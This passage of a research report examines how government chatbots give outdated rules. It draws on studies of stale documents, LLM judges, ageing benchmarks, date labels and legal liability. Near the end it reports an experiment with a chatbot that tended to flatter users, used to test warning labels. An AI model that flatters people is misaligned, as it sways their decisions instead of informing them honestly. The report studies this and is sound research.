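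Transitional rules are even harder because they keep an old rule in force for some people after a new one takes effect. Bae studied one in South Korea, which changed its definition of a small or medium-sized company on 1 January 2015. Companies that had qualified under the old definition kept their status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits. For a question about March 2017, a date filter would correctly select the new definition, but the chatbot could still give the wrong answer because the exception is in the addenda, a set of provisions at the end of the amending decree, rather than in the main text of the law. A chatbot could also wrongly apply the exception to a later date, because the official text still includes it years after it expired.

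Bae measured how much this exception mattered by comparing a program's results in 10,901 cases with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. Adding the exception to the program raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. Some companies may have misjudged their own status, but the size of the change suggests that leaving out a single transitional rule can cause many wrong answers.

Some answers combine provisions that changed at different times, so one date for a whole document isn't enough. *TimelyRAG* (2026) presents a retrieval method for regulations with successive amendments that matches dates clause by clause, and reports consistent improvements in retrieval. Once a model has the right texts, combining them seems to be a smaller problem. In the German study, average scores were significantly lower for questions with several provisions in only one combination of model and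 setting.

The date on a document may differ from the period it covers. According to Bae, the US tax authorities publish the amounts for each tax year in the autumn before that year begins. Somebody who asks in December about this year's tax therefore needs the document published in autumn of last year, although a newer one is available. Applying the previous year's law to a set of 2,000 tax returns changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them.

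Records of effective dates can also be wrong. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) matched citations in published legal answers to versions of the law, first by date and then by comparing the wording. The two methods gave different versions for 2,520 citations. The largest group of corrections involved the criminal code, whose dates in the dataset were unreliable. Matching by date had linked many answers from 2016 and 2017 to a new code that did not take effect until January 2018.

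Some countries have no official archive to filter. Germany, for example, has no authoritative, machine-readable collection of past versions of its federal statutes, so Prior and colleagues used a private website, buzer.de. The gap may be even bigger for guidance. The tests in Germany and France used statutes, but government chatbots mostly answer from guidance, which editors often rewrite at the same web address. An agency that wants its chatbot to answer questions about the past has to save each old page along with the dates when it applied.

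### When the documents and the model's memory disagree

A model's answer depends on both its training and the documents in its prompt, and when they conflict, there is no guarantee which the model will follow. Sometimes it follows its training, as when Claude 2.1 returned the original wording of a US law instead of the changed version in its prompt. But the documents usually have more influence, even when they are out of date.

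*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 100 of them in law and the rest in medicine, software and online platform policies. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then asked them again with one outdated document in the prompt. A Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, these rates rose to 66% and 75%.

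GOV.UK Chat gives its model a similar instruction. The instruction is sensible if the index is current, because the models in this study followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. But if the index holds an old page, the instruction makes the model less likely to give the correct answer it may have learned in training. Better models don't necessarily avoid this problem. With a single outdated document, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without one.

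These rates probably overstate the risk for a chatbot that retrieves both versions, because they come from models that had only the outdated document. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models with old and current pages together. GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.8% with only the right pages and 64.6% with outdated ones added.

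Adding a date to a document helps models only a little. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their cases and gave models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question so that the document applied in one version but not the other. The models' answers changed only slightly. But when the prompt also gave the date the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47, or in all 50 when the information was in a small table.

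An agency could use this finding by labelling an old passage "applied until 31 December 2024" instead of only "published in 2019". The models had just two answers to choose from, so the benefit may be smaller in open conversation. The agency also has to add the end date later, because it usually doesn't know it when it first publishes a page.

Hu and colleagues also tested live web search, using 144 questions about fast-changing facts in areas such as sport, finance and politics. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.6% from memory and 70.1% with search. Most errors by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro occurred after retrieval, often because conflicting pages misled a model that already had the right evidence. In CIVI, by contrast, most errors occurred during the search. Hu and colleagues ran their models at high reasoning effort, which may have made the searches more thorough. As searching improves,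 choosing between the results is likely to become the main difficulty.

Always choosing the newest page is a poor way to find the version of a rule that applies. When the researchers added pages on the right topic that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell to 55.6%. Many of these pages were newer than the correct one. For a government chatbot, the equivalent would be a recent page about another state's minimum wage.

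Preferring newer documents helps somewhat if their dates are right. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that combined relevance and recency. With it, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. If the dates are wrong, the ranking could favour the outdated document.

### Putting the rules in program code

An agency can also take rates, thresholds and dates away from the language model and write them as an ordinary computer program, an approach known as rules as code. The standard rate of French corporation tax, which Cymbler and colleagues use as an example, would be easy to store this way:

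| Year | Rate |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 33⅓% |
| 2019 | 31% |
| 2020 | 28% |
| 2021 | 26.5% |
| 2022 onwards | 25% |

A program that looks up 2018 in this table will always return 33⅓%. The language model would only have to work out which year the user means, pass it to the program and explain the result.

A program that calculates food assistance or checks Medicaid eligibility also can't finish without facts such as the household's income, so it could stop when one is missing and force the chatbot to ask instead of guessing. In Vals AI's test on food assistance, models did much better when they could ask the person for more information.

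Programmers have been encoding laws since at least 1986, when researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a program. PolicyEngine-US now encodes several years of American tax rules, but people have to update the code by hand when a rule changes. A mistake in a threshold affects everyone whose case depends on it.

Writing the code also means choosing an interpretation of the law. Bae cites an Australian experiment in which legally trained people encoding the Copyright Act produced different results unless they first agreed on key terms. The Korean transitional rule can also be read in two ways. When it expired in 2018, companies above the new limits either lost their status at once or kept it for another three years. The two readings give different results in 189 of the cases Bae studied, and the companies' own statements support immediate loss in 130 of them. Those statements are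 useful evidence of how companies understood the rule, but they don't settle what the law requires.

Language models can also write the code. Bae tested four of them on the Korean rules, giving them different selections of the law, and no way of selecting the provisions worked best for all four. Giving a model the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the code against his own reading of the law than when he graded it against the companies' statements. An agency that checks its code only against its own lawyers' reading could therefore overestimate how well the code works.

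Some rules depend on judgement and can't sensibly be written as code. Germany sets minimum numbers of operations for hospitals, and insurers decide whether a hospital below the minimum may continue, partly by asking whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Over four years, the share of such hospitals that could continue rose from 34% to 64%. A program could compare a hospital's number of operations with the minimum for the right year, but it couldn't have predicted how insurers would apply that phrase.

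## Checking answers for replaced rules

An agency can check each draft answer before the user sees it, or it can regularly ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions and compare the replies with known answers. A check on a draft has to finish within seconds, with no known answer to compare against. Regular tests come too late to stop a particular wrong answer, but they can reveal that the chatbot has been getting a rule wrong.

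The usual check on a draft is whether it is grounded, meaning that the retrieved documents support it. If the index still held the old winter fuel page in November 2025, a draft telling a pensioner that she needed Pension Credit to qualify would pass. A draft that correctly gave the current rule from the model's memory would fail, because the retrieved page didn't support it.

The Government Digital Service also checks the facts in GOV.UK Chat's answers against GOV.UK. Comparing answers with the live site would reveal an old copy of a page in the index, but not a live page that hasn't been updated to match current law.

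### Checking the numbers

An ordinary program can check whether the figures in an answer come from the source. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes such a program in a chatbot that the Mexican state of Tlaxcala runs for 1,143 official procedures. The program finds every sum of money in the language model's draft and every multiple of the UMA, a unit whose value changes each year and is used to set fees and fines. If any of them is missing from the retrieved record, the user instead gets a standard reply built from that record.

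Cruz Degante, who designed the system, tested the program with 40 planted errors and 40 clean drafts. It caught all the errors and raised no false alarms. In eight weeks of public use in early 2026, the language model wrote only 40 of the 380 replies, and the program replaced none of them. Two analysts who hadn't worked on the software found no invented fees in those 40 replies, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could still be almost 9%.

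A figure can appear in the record and still be wrong. If a licence cost 500 pesos to obtain and 300 to renew, an answer that swapped the two would pass the number check. The right fee for the wrong procedure would also pass, as would last year's fee if nobody had updated the record. To avoid reusing old answers, the system ties each saved answer to a digital fingerprint of its record and deletes it after 14 days. But as Cruz Degante acknowledges, the number check misses any reform made after the latest copy of the catalogue. The eight weeks also began after that year's UMA adjustment, so they don't show how the system handles that annual change.

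### LLM judges and incomplete records

Detecting a replaced rule requires a record of which rules have replaced others. The simplest method is to keep a list of replacements with their dates and have a program look up in it every document that an answer cites. An agency could also give the list to an LLM judge, which might detect replacements missing from the list.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify*, tested whether LLM judges check answers for replaced rules. They used documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet and keeps an index of which document replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document.

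Each wrong answer had three correct counterparts, included to catch judges that object to any old document. The first cited the new document. The second cited the old document, but for a date before its replacement existed. The third cited an older document that was still in force because a newer one had updated it without replacing it.

The judges received the titles, dates and summaries of both the older and the newer document, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. They got credit for catching a wrong answer only if they gave the replacement as the reason.

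With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers, and a simple lookup would have caught all 48. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 wrong answers citing those documents each judge caught, and how often it wrongly objected to the 48 answers citing updated documents.

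| | Caught, no record | Caught, incomplete record | Caught, record with warning | False alarms, no record | False alarms, incomplete record | False alarms, record with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple lookup | n/a | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |

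Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection at all. The same thing happened when the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves had 12 in common.

When the record instead read "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini caught 6 of the 24, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none. The false words "in force" therefore don't seem to have been the main problem, and an agency can't solve the problem just by wording its list carefully.

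Warning the judges that the record omitted some replacements worked much better. Gemini and GPT-5.5 returned almost or entirely to their results without the record. Claude regained all 8 catches it had lost, too few for the improvement to be statistically significant. Gemma regained only 5 of the 13 it had lost.

The warning also brought back false alarms, even though the record was right about those documents. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record. Suppose a chatbot gives 24 answers citing replaced rules that are missing from the list, and 1,000 citing rules that have been updated but still apply. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would catch 23 of the 24 with the warning instead of 9, but would also wrongly object to about 170 of the 1,000. Those false alarms might be acceptable if an objection only triggers a second check, but not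 if it blocks the answer.

In a later run, Shah and colleagues let the judges report conflicts between the record and the documents. Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 missing replacements, and no other judge did so for more than three. An agency using a judge like Gemini could send those conflicts to a staff member.

An agency could also have a program do the lookup in the list and show the judge only the documents. The researchers didn't test this combination, but their counts imply that with Gemma it would catch 37 of the 48 replaced documents, compared with 29 when Gemma has the record and the warning. It would also raise six false alarms instead of one. With the other three models, it would catch at most one more replaced document.

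### Internet standards and public rules

The documents in this test were internet standards, so the results may not carry over to public-service rules. The test covered only the replacement of whole documents, whereas public rules often change when one threshold or paragraph is amended. On a site such as GOV.UK, editors rewrite guides at the same web address, so a list of replaced documents would also have to track versions of each page.

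The standards were probably easier to match, too. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new titles were nearly identical, and the judges seem to have treated similar titles as a sign of replacement. In the 15 pairs with different titles, Claude caught only 7 replacements from the documents alone, and Gemma caught 2. The UK's winter fuel regulations of 2024 and 2025 would be an easy pair, because their titles are almost the same. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act would be harder, because its title doesn't suggest that it changed who can get food assistance.

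The judges also always had the newer document to compare with the old one, which a chatbot's judge won't have if the index holds only the old page. The researchers removed replacements at random, but a real list is most likely to lack the latest changes, which are often the ones people ask about.

The researchers first tried the test on real regulations, using 111 documents about rooftop solar power from eight Indian jurisdictions. No official record showed which clauses had changed, so an AI system extracted one. AI also helped build the answer key, but human reviewers reached a different outcome on 18 of 60 cases and judged only 57% of the supposedly correct answers they checked to be correct. The researchers therefore based none of their main findings on this material. An agency that wants to test a judge on its own rules would need people to establish the right answers first.

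### Test questions that go out of date

Repeated tests compare a chatbot's answers with correct answers that someone has worked out in advance. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a frozen set of important test cases and running it whenever the model, its instructions, the ranking of search results or the document collection changes significantly. This works well for finding damage from a software update but badly for changes in the law. If a rule changes and nobody updates the page, nothing in the system has changed, so the tests don't run. Once someone updates the page, the chatbot's correct new answer no longer matches the frozen one, and the test reports an error.

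Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this problem in five popular tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. By July 2025, the expected answers were outdated for 24% to 64% of the questions whose answers can change. One test still gave China as the most populous country. Models lost marks for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of these questions, depending on the model and the test. The figures are approximate because the researchers found the current answers with an automated search that was about 90% accurate.

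Tests of public rules may go out of date faster, since many tax and benefit rates change on the same day each year. CitizenQuery-UK had this problem from the start. Majithia and colleagues stored the source page's address with each question, so a tester can find the questions that an edit might affect. The test set for Portugal's gov.pt chatbot also stores these addresses, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026).

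A web address doesn't show which version of the page an answer came from. Cymbler and colleagues tied each expected answer to a dated version of French tax law. Ahmed and colleagues keep fixed copies of the question set for their test of outdated documents and plan to log later changes with their sources and effective dates. Old results therefore remain comparable when a rule changes again.

### A test that follows the law

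An agency could combine these methods. Two questions about New York City's minimum wage, which rose on 1 January 2024, show how it would work:

| | Current wage | Past wage |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the minimum wage in New York City? | What was the minimum wage here in December 2023? |
| As-of date | The day of the test | December 2023 |
| Expected answer | $15 until 31 December 2023, then $16 | $15 |
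| Answer from the wrong version | $15, from 1 January 2024 | $16 |
| Source | The state's wage rules in force that day | The state's wage rules in force that month |

When the state publishes a new rate, a program flags every question tied to the old text. A reviewer then updates the expected answer to the question about the current wage, effective 1 January, and leaves the other question unchanged. Questions should be tied to the law itself, because if the city updated its guidance page late, a test tied to that page would still count $15 as correct.

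A magazine found MyCity's wage error on 5 April, but city staff would probably have found it on 1 January if they had asked the chatbot about the current wage every day. By continuing to ask until it gave the new rate, they could also have measured how long it took to update. They would have needed to ask several times a day, because a chatbot's answers vary. One that gave the old rate half the time would pass five tests in a row only about 3% of the time.

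A program can mark most of the answers by looking for the expected figure. Cymbler and colleagues chose this method over an LLM judge because they feared a judge would share the models' bias towards current law. For example, a judge might accept 25% as the French corporation tax rate for 2018 because 25% is the current rate. But a program that searches for "$16" would also pass an answer that gave $15 as the current wage and $16 as next year's, so someone should read any answer that contains both figures.

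Many rules can't be stated as a number. Ahmed and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare each response with the current and outdated answers and label which one it matched, if either. Its labels agreed with the final human labels on 92.5% of 200 responses. The two people who first labelled the responses agreed on only 76%, so some of these decisions were hard. This method also counts outdated answers separately from other mistakes, which the published accuracy tests of government chatbots haven't done.

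Reviewing the questions takes the most work. CitizenQuery-UK has about eight questions for each source page, so edits to 100 pages would flag roughly 800 questions, and many of those edits would be trivial. An agency could start with the rates and thresholds that people ask about most, particularly those with a known date for the next change.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) already tests changes to GOV.UK Chat against questions with known answers, and its tool *govuk-chat-evaluation* compares expected and actual output for separate parts of the system. GDS also monitors live answers and flags possible problems for staff to review. GDS's account of this work doesn't cover how staff revise the expected answers when a rule changes.

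Other British departments can use a shared AI testing framework that covers generative AI, according to *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post on the Central Digital and Data Office's blog, reports that a beta version came out in June 2025. The closest published example of testing timed to a rule change is probably from Canada, where staff tested AI Answers as soon as the 2025 budget pages went up.

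## Telling users how current an answer is

Even a well-tested chatbot will sometimes give an outdated rule, and the person asking usually can't tell. An agency can make such errors easier to notice by showing a date with the answer, warning of a change, or saying when the chatbot couldn't confirm the rule. These notices help only if the system has the right information and the user pays attention.

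### Which date to show

A chatbot could show at least five dates, and a user could wrongly take any of them to mean that the answer is correct today.

| Date | What it tells the user | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule took effect | Which events the rule might cover | A later rule may have replaced it |
| When someone last changed the page | When an editor last worked on it | A page edited yesterday for a typing error may still state last year's rule |
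| When someone last confirmed the page | When a person last checked it | The rule may have changed the next day |
| When the index copied the page | How old the chatbot's text is | A new copy of an outdated page is still outdated |
| The model's training cutoff | Which events came too late for its training | The model may not know every rule up to that date |

The most useful dates to show are probably the rule's effective date and the date it was last confirmed. The first helps people see whether the rule covers their case, and the second shows how long a change could have gone unnoticed. Suppose MyCity had labelled its $15 minimum wage "last confirmed October 2023". In April 2024, an employer who knew that minimum wages often rise in January would have been suspicious, but one who didn't might have thought six months was recent enough. Adding the date of the next scheduled change could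 help both.

The training cutoff is the least useful date for a chatbot that answers from retrieved pages. A model trained in 2025 can state a 2026 rule correctly if it retrieves the right page.

The age of the chatbot's copy of a page matters most in the hours after a rule changes. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked commercial AI search services about test pages, edited the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service started giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the edited page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still used the old text. Showing the time of the latest fetch could therefore make an outdated answer look current. Only Anthropic's developer interface reported when it had retrieved a page, and none of the services showed this to the public.

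Software can also pick the wrong date from a page. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a comparison of Google with AI search tools, looked for dates in each page's code and visible text, and used the publication date when it found several. That is reasonable for product reviews, which were among the pages it studied. But if an agency published a guide in 2014 and rewrote it last week, a government chatbot using the same method would date the guide to 2014.

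### Ways to signal a possible change

Dated source links are the easiest signal to add to a system that already provides links. GOV.UK Chat links to the guidance behind its answers and tells users when to check it, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Adding dates means storing one with each passage and labelling what it refers to. The link opens the live page, while the answer may come from an older copy, so a user who compares the two might spot a change, but most people won't. For an archive that nobody updates, even a publication year helps. A link labelled "2012" would have warned readers that the Icelandic articles Einarsson and colleagues tested were old.

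An "as of" statement puts the date in the answer, for example "For winter 2024-25, you needed Pension Credit or a similar benefit." To write one, the system needs the date of the user's events and the version of the rule that applied then. If the date is missing, the answer can state which period it assumes so that the user can correct it.

A program should use a record of the rule to fill in the date shown with an answer, because a model can attach today's date to an old answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged provinces. Ten of twelve models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers when they had today's date in their standing instructions but no reasoning mode. Putting a date in the question worked better, and combining it with reasoning eliminated these outdated answers in all but one of the models tested.

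To warn of a recent or coming change, a system needs a list of changes with their effective dates, each linked to the questions it affects. Someone also has to leave out trivial amendments and separate law from proposals. Gaps in the list are a serious problem because users may take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing has changed. LLM judges made a similar mistake when they had an incomplete record of replaced documents.

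A chatbot can report that two sources disagree only if it retrieves both and recognises the conflict. Different answers don't always conflict. GOV.UK's winter fuel guidance for 2024-25 and for 2025-26 would give many pensioners opposite answers, each correct for its own winter. A chatbot that ignored the dates would wrongly report a disagreement. If all its sources repeated the same outdated rule, it would have no disagreement to report.

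Declining to answer works best when the chatbot also refers the user to someone who can. The chatbot must first recognise that its evidence is insufficient, which the models in CitizenQuery-UK almost never did. An outdated page makes this especially hard because it seems to answer the question completely. Referrals can also fail. Vals AI reports that waits on state food-assistance phone lines routinely exceed an hour, and Canadian auditors found that tax agents often gave wrong answers to callers who got through.

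Any agency can add a general disclaimer, because adding one requires no information about the answer. But MyCity's notice was the same for correct and outdated answers, so it didn't help users decide which to check.

### A changed licence process in Atlanta

Users of Atlanta's chatbot described what happens when it has no good answer but its reply doesn't make that clear. The chatbot handles 311 requests (non-emergency matters such as potholes and missed rubbish collections) and answers questions about city services. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 residents, community leaders and officials and on 144 survey comments from January 2023 to April 2024.

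One interviewee asked the chatbot how to get a business licence, a process that had changed in recent years. It returned a link to general information about licences instead of the new procedure and forms. The interviewee found this unhelpful and phoned the city. Another complained that when the chatbot lacked the exact information, it gave an answer that was irrelevant or only "somewhat close" instead of a message that it didn't have the information.

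Zhou and colleagues report that having to ask twice took more time and reduced users' trust. A third interviewee wanted the chatbot to transfer people to a live agent when it had difficulty, so they wouldn't have to start again by phone.

The chatbot matched keywords, so a newer system would probably find a better page, but users could still be unsure whether that page described the new process. A note such as "this procedure changed in 2023" would have resolved the interviewee's doubt, if the city had recorded the change. The study can't show how common the problem was, since only one interviewee described a changed rule and most interviewees were unusually interested in civic affairs.

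### The winter fuel answer in two forms

Suppose the woman in Leeds with a £40,000 pension asks a chatbot in December 2026 whether she has to give back this winter's payment, and what will happen to her monthly income. A chatbot that had retrieved only the government's policy paper might answer:

> Yes. Because your income is over £35,000, HMRC will take back your £200 Winter Fuel Payment through your tax. From April 2027 it will collect for two winters at once, at about £33 a month.

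With both the policy paper and GOV.UK's current guide, it could give a more careful answer:

> Yes, under the rules for winter 2026-27. Because your income is over £35,000, HMRC will take back your £200 Winter Fuel Payment through your tax. In 2027 it will start collecting for two winters at once, at about £33 a month. GOV.UK's pages disagree about when this starts. The current guide gives January, and a policy paper from November 2025 gives April. The guide is newer, so plan for January, and ask HMRC if you need to be sure.
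>
> Source: Winter Fuel Payment, GOV.UK (copied 4 December 2026)

The second answer is more than twice as long, mostly because it covers the disagreement. That detail is worth including because the month affects her budget. If she relied on the first answer and the guide was right, she would have about £50 less than she expected between January and March.

The phrase "for winter 2026-27" is short and would help someone who meant to ask about an earlier payment. The copy date is less useful, because a copy made that day could still contain an outdated timetable. She doesn't need further details, such as when the charge became law, to plan her spending.

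The first answer could also have a dated link. The policy paper's date, November 2025, would then be her only clue that the timetable might have changed, and she would have to guess that a year was long enough for it to change.

### The Missouri conversation

The sample conversation that Vals AI published with *Public Benefits Bench* shows a model dealing with a rule it couldn't confirm. A simulated client asks how long leftover food-assistance money stays on her card after she stops being eligible in Missouri. Under federal rules, states remove unused benefits after 274 days, but each state chooses how to count the days. A state can restart the count after any purchase, or it can take the stricter option, under which each month's deposit expires 274 days after the state issued it, even if the client keeps using her card.

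The model cited a federal memo, which it dated 18 November 2025, that strongly encouraged states to adopt the stricter option. It found no public page confirming Missouri's choice and said the state's internal policy memos were password-protected, so it recommended spending each deposit within nine months. When the client asked whether it was sure which option applied, it replied that it couldn't confirm this and wouldn't guess. It then calculated that her deposits of 10 May and 7 June 2026 could expire around 8 February and 8 March 2027, and suggested spending everything by late January.

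This is good advice because the stricter deadline never comes later than the other one, so meeting it keeps the client safe under either option. According to Vals AI's notes for the question, Missouri uses the stricter option. If the model had assumed the other one, which it described as more common among states, the client could have lost money.

Planning for the stricter rule works here because the only downside for the client is having to buy food sooner. It would be worse advice for someone who didn't know whether a new work requirement applied to her, because she might assume it did and not apply for benefits she was entitled to.

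The memo's date is less certain than the model made it seem. The file the model linked to has "20250811" in its name, which looks like 11 August 2025 rather than the date the model gave. Either date could be right, or they could refer to different stages of the same document. The difference matters little to the client, because the memo encouraged states to switch but didn't change Missouri's rule. But if a deadline had depended on the memo's date, the model's precise answer would have given her false confidence.

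The conversation's main drawback is its length. The first reply is about a thousand words long, including sources, and the second is longer. The essential advice comes early, but the model follows it with a table of both options, details of a separate summer programme for children and several phone numbers. Its second reply gives three conflicting sets of opening hours for one of the phone lines. The simulated client read all this and summarised it in under 300 words. A real client reading on her phone might stop at the table's line "Any purchase resets the clock", which describes the option Missouri doesn't use. LITRG had a similar worry about GOV.UK Chat's reply on the £33,000 pension.

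Two sentences would have been enough at first: "Spend each month's deposit within nine months, because Missouri may remove it after that even if you keep using the card. I couldn't confirm this with a Missouri source, so call the state if the exact date matters." The model could have given the rest when the client asked.

The Open Data Institute, which led the work on CitizenQuery-UK, reports that models' factual accuracy dropped when researchers made them answer more concisely. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which gives credit for covering more of the expected facts. Even so, an agency that shortens its chatbot's answers should check that they still include the warnings.

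The conversation passed only three of its five grading checks. Vals AI doesn't identify the two failures, but one check required the answer to state Missouri's rule, so the model probably failed that check by declining to confirm the rule. If so, it got no more credit for admitting uncertainty than it would have for naming the wrong option. A developer who wanted a higher score would have a reason to make the model guess.

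### Whether people act on the signals

Researchers have tested how people respond to source links, confidence labels and warnings, but mostly with general chatbots. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarises 18 studies of how people use AI systems that can be wrong. None of them tested a government chatbot or varied the date shown with an answer. The other experiments described here didn't either, so their results are only indirect evidence about signals that a rule may be outdated.

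People rarely open source links. In Ouyang and Narechania's (2026) *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots and judged the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT's sources attracted the most attention, but the students clicked on them only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22%. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they were told to judge accuracy, so someone with an ordinary question about a benefit might well click less.

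People report more checking in surveys. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. About 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common method was to look up more information online, which would not show up as a click on the chatbot's own links.

Sources seem to help when people use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people received difficult factual questions along with answers prepared in advance using AI. Providing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Explanations made them more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. A chatbot that explains an outdated rule could therefore be more persuasive than one that only states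 it.

The layout of sources may also matter. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write short essays with an AI assistant that displayed its sources in one of four ways. When answers contained many citations, people who saw the source details beside the relevant text scored higher on critical thinking than the other groups. However, everyone had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment doesn't show that people would look at sources if they didn't have to.

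Expressions of uncertainty had only small effects in the largest of these experiments. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some of the answers were badly wrong, including one that gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Answers compared | Average rating |
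|---|---|
| Correct | 3.78 |
| Wrong | 3.63 |
| Labelled high confidence | 3.77 |
| Labelled low confidence | 3.62 |

One of the low-confidence messages told readers that not all the sources agreed, much like the disagreement notice in the winter fuel example. The effect of low confidence didn't differ significantly between types of label, or between right and wrong answers, so a warning like this helps only if the system puts it on the answers that need it. The participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, and nothing depended on their ratings. A pensioner with money at stake might react more strongly.

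High confidence can also discourage checking. In interviews for the same study, one of eight participants took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she didn't have to. A label such as "confirmed 4 December" could have the same effect, particularly if the check covered only the official page and not the law behind it.

General disclaimers have the weakest evidence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a banner that stayed above the chat while people talked with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Among 2,610 people, a basic notice that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. Stronger warnings about flattery made people see the chatbot as less objective and lower in quality, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. In another study, which Blanchard and colleagues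 review, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found more errors after reading a description of where the AI system tended to fail. A food-assistance chatbot could similarly warn users that the rules for immigrants changed in July 2025 and that its answer might not reflect this. That would take much more work than a general disclaimer, because staff would have to know which rules had changed and which questions they affected.

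An agency could test the idea with volunteers before using it. Researchers would give volunteers an answer based on last year's winter fuel rule, add the effective date for one group and a specific warning for another, and count how many in each group noticed that the answer was out of date. Other volunteers should get a correct answer with the same date or warning, to check that the warning doesn't make people reject every answer.

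## What happens to people who relied on a wrong answer

Warnings and dates can't help someone who has already acted on an outdated answer. Suppose a New York café owner asked MyCity about the minimum wage in January 2024, got the outdated answer of $15 an hour, and paid her staff that rate until early April. She would owe each full-time worker about $540 in back pay. Under state law, they could also claim up to the same amount in damages, unless she showed a good-faith reason for thinking she was paying enough.

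She might ask a court to hold the government to the chatbot's answer, so that $15 counted as the legal wage for those three months. Her workers, who never used the chatbot, would then lose the difference. Relief from penalties would spare her the extra damages but not the back pay. She could also seek compensation from the city, but only for what the answer cost her, and with the right answer she would have paid the higher wage anyway. A fourth remedy, more time to meet a deadline, wouldn't help her but could help a pensioner who claimed a heating payment too late because a chatbot gave her the previous winter's rule.

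Compensation matters more to people who would have acted differently if they had known the rule. For instance, someone who believed GOV.UK Chat's answer about giving a house to a sister could owe tens of thousands of pounds in capital gains tax on a gift he would not otherwise have made.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline wouldn't consider requests after travel.

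Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. The duty of care came from their commercial relationship as service provider and customer.

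Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, because customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another.

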